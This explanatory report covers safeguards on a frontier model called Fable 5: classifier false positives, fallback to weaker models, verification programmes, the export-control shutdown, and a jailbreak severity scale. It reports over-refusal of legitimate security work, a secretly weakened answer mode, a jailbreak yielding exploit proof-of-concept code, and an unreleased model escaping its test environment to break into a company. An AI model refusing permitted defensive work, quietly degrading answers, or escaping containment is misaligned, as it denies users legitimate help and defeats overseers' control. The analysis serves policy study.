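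| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from errors |

Penetration testing means attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The safety margin consists mostly of low-risk dual-use requests, plus some benign requests that look similar.

The boundary between the two dual-use categories moves as other models improve. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic wants to block it from searching for that kind. Once many models can find it, blocking Fable 5 would deprive defenders of a tool without doing much to stop attackers.

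A false-positive rate can leave out much of the burden on legitimate users. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. Blocking a penetration tester who has a signed contract therefore doesn't count as a false positive, because the policy is to block penetration testing. Anthropic acknowledges that even the prohibited category includes techniques that defenders use regularly.

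### Why defenders look like attackers

A defender often has to understand an attack to stop it, and may ask the same question about malware as someone who wants to use it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts were legitimate, but three language models refused 12.2% of them.

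The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (making a system harder to break into) and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. They refused no requests to analyse logs, a task that involves few of the words an attacker would use. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

But vocabulary explains less than this comparison suggests. Judging by the percentages, only about 5% of the prompts contained such words, so most of the refused prompts didn't. Campbell and colleagues also found that attack words and claims of permission together predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning predicted them well. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, which is harder to fix than a reaction to a few words.

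Telling the model that a task was authorised didn't reduce refusals. It refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention but kept the task, the first rate fell to 13.7%. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack words and a claim of authorisation, but judging by its other figures, there were only about ten of these.

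The models all dated from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so the rates don't describe current products. The researchers also measured only the models' own refusals, with no separate classifiers in place. Authorisation remains a problem, though, because anyone can type "I have permission".

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 had similar trouble. CSO, a security publication, reported that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, had routine incident response and basic forensics diverted to a weaker model during his first tests. Anthropic classes incident response as benign in its July list. Lee's account is one person's early impression, but a wide safety margin would produce this result.

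### Falling back to a weaker model

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs). Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told users when it did so. According to Anthropic's early figures, this happened in under 5% of sessions.

For many questions, an answer from Opus 4.8 is nearly as useful as one from Fable 5, and much better than a refusal. The people who lose most are those who need what only the stronger model can do. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a guide from the cloud storage company Box, cites Anthropic's results on a test of finding vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, succeeded 88.4% of the time, while Fable 5 scored zero. Anthropic ran its cyber tests with fallback switched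 off, so a real user would have received Opus 4.8's answer instead.

Anthropic initially treated requests about developing frontier AI models differently, without telling the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a silent switch to a less capable model, but the system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), states that Fable 5 would keep answering with its effectiveness deliberately limited. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

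After AI researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and announced on 10 June that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Fallback for cybersecurity and biology requests had been visible from the start (Fortune, 2026).

A silent safeguard, which weakens an answer without telling the user, gives an attacker less information than a refusal about where the boundary lies, but it can do more harm to a legitimate user. A user who knows that a request was blocked can rephrase it or try another model. If the answer was secretly weakened instead, the user may rely on it, or spend days looking for the fault in their own work.

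Anthropic acknowledged that when Fable 5 returned in July, its new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had built the classifier to block the jailbreak that prompted the export controls, and it stopped that technique in over 99% of cases. The jailbreak had got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. According to the SANS Institute, the security specialist Katie Moussouris described this as the "find, fix, and test" loop that defenders run every day, so it isn't surprising that a classifier trained to block it also caught ordinary programming.

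### Why 5% of sessions is not a false-positive rate

The 5% figure counts every fallback, including those caused by real attacks. It is therefore an upper limit on the total disruption, not a measure of the classifiers' mistakes, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out. It is also a share of all sessions, whereas a false-positive rate is a share of harmless requests.

For the same reason, it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system blocked. A session may contain many exchanges, and a single flag is enough for it to count. If each exchange independently has a probability p of triggering a flag, the chance of at least one in a session of n exchanges is

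1 − (1 − p)^n

A system that blocks 0.05% of exchanges could interrupt about 1% of sessions with 20 exchanges and 4.9% of those with 100. Interrupting 5% of ten-exchange sessions would take a flag rate of about 0.5% per exchange, which is ten times as high. These estimates are only a guide, because flags cluster in sessions about sensitive subjects. Fable 5's classifiers also covered far more subjects than the earlier system, which screened for help with weapons.

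An average over all users also doesn't show which users are most affected. As Box points out, security teams' sessions aren't representative. If security work made up 2% of sessions and every one of them fell back, the overall figure could still be under 5%.

### How much have the safeguards improved?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. In August it rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology-related requests were then sent to a weaker model. Students, doctors and patients asking about lab results should have noticed the difference. Research biologists gained much less, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or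 drug development.

The main change for cybersecurity came with Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities. The classifier used to block those requests on purpose, so allowing them doesn't make it more accurate, although the same announcement describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

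False positives that trigger a fallback model may do more harm to legitimate users as the main model improves. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests in most Claude products still go to Opus 4.8, although the company has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If Fable improves with each release and the fallback model stays the same, the gap in capability between them will widen.

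### Keeping customers' data

With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms, so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. It also uses the data to find and reduce false positives. The company promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

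Consumer accounts already had a retention period, so the rule mainly affected businesses. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that it overrode companies' existing zero-retention agreements, with no opt-out. A law firm that had promised clients that no supplier would store their documents would have had to keep those documents out of Fable 5 or renegotiate the promise.

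Anthropic relaxed the rule in September. Eligible customers can now use Fable without retention while they wait for the customer-controlled storage mentioned in the first section. Under that system, the customer's staff will do any human review by default. For everyone else, 30-day retention is still the default with Fable 5.2.

### Identity checks and trusted access

Developers can't verify from a prompt that its author has permission, so they have started to check people outside the conversation. Trusted-access programmes give vetted users looser safeguards or a more capable model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

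| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
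| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure | Organisations only | 25 | None |

Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis, both of which Anthropic listed as benign in July. Some defenders therefore have to apply for reliable access to do work that the company never meant to block.

An individual applicant needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the images, but that Anthropic can view them when necessary. Techzine (2026) reported that, under a privacy policy effective from 8 July, Anthropic may ask any user on a consumer plan, not just applicants, to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances", which the policy doesn't specify.

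Organisations must show that they protect their accounts, since a thief who stole a login would also get the looser safeguards. They must use multi-factor authentication and replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even organisations in the lowest tier will be barred from using long-lived keys. Data retention is compulsory unless the organisation already has an exemption.

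Large companies can meet these requirements more easily than small ones. A new testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A penetration tester who works alone can't get Red Team Access. Security firms need separate approval to use the model for clients. Anthropic may also turn down an organisation because of the legal environment where it operates, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The classifiers may still block permitted work by approved users.

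Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives professional biologists access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development. In partnership with the US government, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by September. Other safeguards, including those for cybersecurity, still apply to them.

### Do safeguards slow defenders more than attackers?

Many security professionals think these defences favour attackers. David J. Bianco of Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". He argues that attackers avoid it because they can use open-weight models that have few restrictions, or remove the safety training from others.

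The main example in *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to Bianco, Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate the break-in, and switching to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, delayed the company's response. Most organisations don't have the expertise to switch as quickly. Forrester is also concerned that businesses depend on safeguards whose scope and sensitivity only Anthropic controls.

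The strength of Bianco's argument depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. He believes they have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If he is right, a refusal from Fable does little to hinder an attacker, but defenders can also switch to open-weight models, and the main burden is the time and skill needed to set them up. If the gap is still large, refusals hurt defenders more, but they also deny attackers help from a much more capable model. Defenders are clearly at a disadvantage in an emergency, because they have to respond at once while an attacker can prepare a model in advance.

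Anthropic replies that its strongest models could give attackers help they can't get elsewhere, and that strict safeguards allowed an earlier release. It says waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, leaving most users without the model during that time. The company has since narrowed its safeguards, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* sets out plans to put the model into existing security tools and widen the verification programme.

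Trusted access resolves much of the complaint for organisations that enrol before they need it. A company that discovers the restrictions during a break-in would wait about two days for Defense Access, even if Anthropic met its target. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse legitimate work and to have another model ready.

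## What happened when a government held a developer to account for a jailbreak?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, three days after its release, when officials learned of a jailbreak. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model. Anthropic later pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. The two sides therefore argued about the standard while the model was offline.

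### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted organisations that use the model to find and fix flaws in software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment.

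Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

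At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. They cited a national security threat but gave no details. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Its other models stayed online.

Many people who lost access had no connection to the dispute. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes the British MP Al Carns, who said companies in the UK had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it.

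### Why an order about foreign nationals closed the model to everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer the two models to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the US deemed-export rule, Lawfare explains, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. On Commerce's reading, letting a Canadian engineer in Seattle use Fable 5 was like shipping the model to Canada. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

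Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not whether someone in Seattle is Canadian. Many requests also came from other companies' software, on behalf of staff Anthropic had never dealt with. Because the order took effect immediately and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it, Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for Americans too.

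### Did Commerce have the authority?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. One comes from a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

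The regulation did not fit the order well, because the order applied to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown's lawyers also note that the bureau in charge of export controls issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors didn't think the bureau already had it.

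Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from Commerce, that access to Fable gives the technology away. Users see only the model's answers, never its parameters, but a rival can collect answers in bulk and train another model on them. The essay compares this with ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work out the source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version, so it's hard to see why the rule should cover a model's answers.

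Lawfare judged the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for.

Members of Congress also had questions about the order. A letter to Lutnick dated 18 June described it as what appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

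The letter let the government act within hours, but without having to show that the jailbreak was dangerous. Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military intelligence obtaining the models but did not explain how the jailbreak contributed to it. He threatened penalties only for ignoring the licence requirement, so Anthropic faced no penalty for releasing a model whose safeguards someone could bypass.

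### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw?

David Sacks, an administration adviser and its former "AI czar", gave the government's version on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could not be serious. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency because it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

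Other officials gave similar accounts. One told Politico, in a remark Bracy quotes, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), officials claimed that the bypass had opened up Mythos's full hacking abilities. They thought Anthropic could have avoided the controls by taking their concerns more seriously.

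A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included a deadline but no details. That evening, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already public and that other models could find without any bypass.

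These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Fable 5 was still running hours after the 90-minute deadline, so Anthropic clearly didn't withdraw it when officials asked. But the fix that eventually satisfied the government, a newly trained classifier, took about two weeks of joint work. If the company's source described the deadline accurately, withdrawing the model was the only thing Anthropic could have done in time. Officials may have taken Anthropic's argument that the finding was minor as a refusal to act on it.

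### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Whether Anthropic's response was reasonable depends partly on what the jailbreak made possible. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

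The researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 produced repairs, and the researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris doesn't think this counts as a bypass, because it is what defenders most need from an AI model. She thinks no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software.

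Anthropic describes the most worrying output differently, as code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a script that checks a repair often has to try the attack. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said the White House seemed to have been alarmed by such a proof of concept. He explained that it can give a hacker a blueprint but also helps a security team protect its systems. He said that turning one into a fully automated attack required Mythos.

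Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. The models that found the same flaws included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June, and SC Media counted more than 100 two days later. The signatories, who included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, argued that Anthropic's models were very good at finding flaws but not uniquely so. They thought Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so taking Fable 5 away would hurt defenders without doing much to stop attackers.

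Moussouris acknowledges that most of the signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about the jailbreak itself. The letter is better evidence of how much security professionals thought they were losing.

The technical evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the output was nothing special, but it is weaker on whether the technique could have produced something worse. Researchers can easily check a model's answers when they test it on known or planted flaws. Weaker models may find those flaws too, so such a test can't show whether the technique would have led Fable 5 to a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and Moussouris saw nothing to justify the order. The officials who told Fox Business that the technique had unlocked everything offered no technical evidence.

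### What else worried the government

Officials were nervous for reasons besides the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. If so, at least one agency wanted controls before Amazon had found anything.

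Part of the concern was who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to the Post, officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports named the company involved as SK Telecom, which denied there was any basis for linking it with China.

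Semafor also reported a suspicion about a China-linked group, but later accounts of its story differ. Tom's Hardware wrote that the group was suspected of having gained access to Mythos, whereas Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, wrote that it was suspected of having used Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

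The two sides were already in a legal fight. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export controls.

These concerns help to explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't explain that by itself. According to Axios' *Scoop*, an official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Repairing Fable 5's safeguards would not have met that condition. The case therefore doesn't show clearly what a government would do about a jailbreak alone.

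### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Commerce led the technical discussions, but the NSA, the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office also took part. One source thought this was far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally require.

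Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the model's licence requirement. This let a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5, while the public still couldn't use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government trusted those users. Fable 5 was meant for anyone to use, so its release depended on its safeguards.

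Fable 5 came back with the new classifier described earlier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

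Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after the export-control bureau reassessed the risk of diversion, according to his post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic made four public commitments at the same time:

- For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give chosen agencies earlier access to the models and their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before release.
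- When it learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate, notify the government and share any new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computation for government testing.
- It will help to develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

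That reservation gives the commitments more force than an ordinary voluntary pledge. But Anthropic's public version sets no deadline for notifying the government and doesn't define a "significant" jailbreak, so the two sides could easily disagree again about whether a finding qualifies.

### A standard that no developer can meet

Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Sacks publicly described a narrower demand, only for a fix to this jailbreak, so it isn't certain that the government ever formally made the broader one. If it did, no developer could have complied. Many security experts told Fortune's reporters that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that nobody knows how to prevent this. Anthropic had said the same when it launched Fable 5, and OpenAI takes a similar view.

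Even if a developer built a perfect safeguard, no number of failed attacks could prove that it was perfect. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one in a million attacks of a given kind would succeed takes about three million attempts without a success.

On 30 June, the government accepted much less than perfect protection. If the new classifier missed 1% of attempts, each independent of the others, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past it within 69 tries.

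Anthropic adds that the model's answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to only one technique. Blocking that technique removed the immediate cause of the dispute, but another jailbreak could raise the same questions.

A workable standard would have to say how much harm a jailbreak must make possible before the developer has to act. A rough way to think about this is

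added risk = chance that an attacker uses the jailbreak × extra harm it makes possible

where the extra harm is what the attacker could do beyond what other available tools already allow. Anthropic's argument was that the second factor was zero, in which case the first doesn't matter.

Officials compared models rather than their outputs. One told Axios that the government hadn't restricted other models because none on the market had reached the level of Mythos. On that view, any way past the barrier between Fable and Mythos is alarming, even if the first output it yields is unremarkable.

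The officials' approach could close a model over a trivial finding. Anthropic's approach relies on testers to demonstrate the serious output before an attacker does, and they may fail. Anthropic's approach is still the better starting point, because only it can separate a minor jailbreak from a universal one. It would need further testing of what a technique can do, so that nobody judges the technique by a few easy examples.

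A standard also needs a fair procedure. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. The open letter asked for something similar. Giving the developer the evidence before the deadline ran out would have been an obvious improvement in this case.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic responded by drafting a way to grade jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version in July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

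| Axis | Question | What earns a low or zero score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does the output take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work on? | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns the technique into a working attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
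| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation is about skill with language models, so a jailbreak could be very useful to a hacker but too awkward for most hackers to use. The top score of 4 for capability gain goes to a jailbreak that gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs hacking expertise to pick out what works.

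The total of the four scores determines which of five levels a jailbreak gets: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a single output is very dangerous, if the developer can't fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another one. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

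Anthropic illustrates the rule about capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have had a high capability gain because it gave attackers something new. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer, the gain is zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The severity therefore falls from a serious level to CJS-0.

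This makes the scale sensible for setting priorities, since there is little point in rushing to withhold what anyone can already find. But it also makes one developer's score depend on other developers' safeguards. If a competitor releases a capable model that anyone can easily jailbreak, the capability gain from jailbreaking Fable 5 could fall to zero for many tasks, even though the world has become more dangerous.

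### Scoring the Amazon finding

The scale didn't exist in June, but applying it to Amazon's finding shows where the two sides disagreed. Two assessors could both give it 2 for breadth, because the technique worked on several flaws, and 1 for ease, because the researchers had to do several steps by hand.

Discoverability is harder to judge. Amazon reported the technique privately, which points to a low score. But if Moussouris is right that defenders ask for this kind of help every day, other people would soon find it on their own. Suppose the assessors compromise on 2.

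An assessor who accepts Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would give the finding zero for capability gain, and it would be CJS-0. One who thought that it gave attackers a slight advantage would score it

1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6

and one who believed the officials' claim about the full abilities of Mythos might make it

4 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 9

Moving from zero to one on the first axis therefore adds six points, while a one-point increase on any of the other three adds only one. Disagreements among the assessors about those three axes would affect the result less.

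The scale gives the two sides a more precise question, whether other available tools can do the same thing, and they could test this as Anthropic did with its eight models. But the result depends on who chooses the comparison models and the test cases. A developer that wants to keep its product online has a reason to choose easy cases, while an official who already distrusts the developer has a reason to assume the worst. An independent assessor with access to the report, the model and its competitors would be more credible than either.

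Moussouris's argument is also hard to reconcile with the scale. She opposed the controls partly because nobody could remove the behaviour without damaging the model, but under the draft, the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise a jailbreak's severity. The two views are compatible only if the behaviour gives attackers nothing new, which is again a question for the first axis.

Anthropic called the July version an early draft and asked for criticism. Neither that draft nor the Frontier Model Forum's later proposal would have bound the government in June. A shared scale will prevent a repeat only if officials agree to use it before they set a deadline.

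### How the government treated GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked for this. OpenAI told the government who was taking part. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the request reportedly came from concerns about cyberattacks similar to those behind the action against Anthropic. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default.

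OpenAI's users lost much less than Anthropic's, because the delayed launch kept them waiting for a model they had never used, whereas the order of 12 June switched off one that companies had already built into their products. OpenAI also had time to plan, and the government's request let it choose partners without having to check every user's nationality.

AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, while nobody had found one for Fable 5. If the severity of known jailbreaks had determined the government's response, GPT-5.6 would have been the more likely target for an emergency order. However, AISI tested GPT-5.6 before release, when OpenAI could still fix the problems it found.

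A capability threshold explains the government's actions on both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 better than jailbreaks do. After the June order, an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. The government asked for GPT-5.6 to be delayed even though no jailbreak had been publicly reported, apparently because the model was close enough to that level. The Fable 5 jailbreak determined when the government acted, but the government seems to have been watching so closely because of the model's abilities.

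The executive order of 2 June had made pre-release review voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing system. In principle, OpenAI could therefore refuse the request, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best model in an afternoon. One person familiar with the events told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

Such a regime can reach only some developers. Isaac Harris, who runs the Frontier Security Institute, an AI and national security nonprofit, told Thomas and colleagues that it wasn't clear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer guardrails. Commerce can require a licence from Anthropic or ask OpenAI to wait, but neither measure would affect an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

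## Who is liable when a safeguard is bypassed and someone is harmed?

The export controls on Fable 5 took a product offline but did not address compensation. If a jailbreak contributes to an injury, the injured person normally has to sue the person who used the jailbreak, the model's developer, or both. In the United States, such suits mostly fall under tort law, which covers wrongs for which courts award compensation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects tort law to remain the main legal control on leading AI developers until governments regulate them more firmly.

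Suppose an attacker jailbreaks a model to write ransomware and locks a hospital's computers with it, and a patient gets worse because treatment is delayed. If the attacker couldn't have written the ransomware alone, the developer's release of the model was one cause of the injury, along with the attacker's crime. The developer is to blame only if it also did something wrong, such as leaving out an affordable safeguard.

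Owing compensation is different from being at fault. A developer with a carelessly weak safeguard owes no compensation if no attacker ever exploits it. The law also sometimes makes people pay for harm that wasn't their fault. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable for any injuries the animal causes, whatever precautions the owner took.

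### Negligence

A person who sues a developer for negligence has to prove that it owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would, and that this lack of care caused an injury of a kind the law compensates.

Companies generally owe a duty of care to people whom their own conduct puts at risk of physical injury, but they have no general duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes. Either rule could apply to a developer whose model helps an attacker. In a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, while OpenAI presents itself as a bystander. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing the attacker's plans and that the law did not oblige it to alert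 anyone.

The duty is narrower when the only loss is financial. A shop that loses a week's sales because of a cyberattack on its payment provider may have no negligence claim, even if a developer was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should extend the duty to some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

### How much care is reasonable?

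In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the judge Learned Hand wrote a test for carelessness as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 0.5%. The expected saving is

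(2% − 0.5%) × $500 million = $7.5 million

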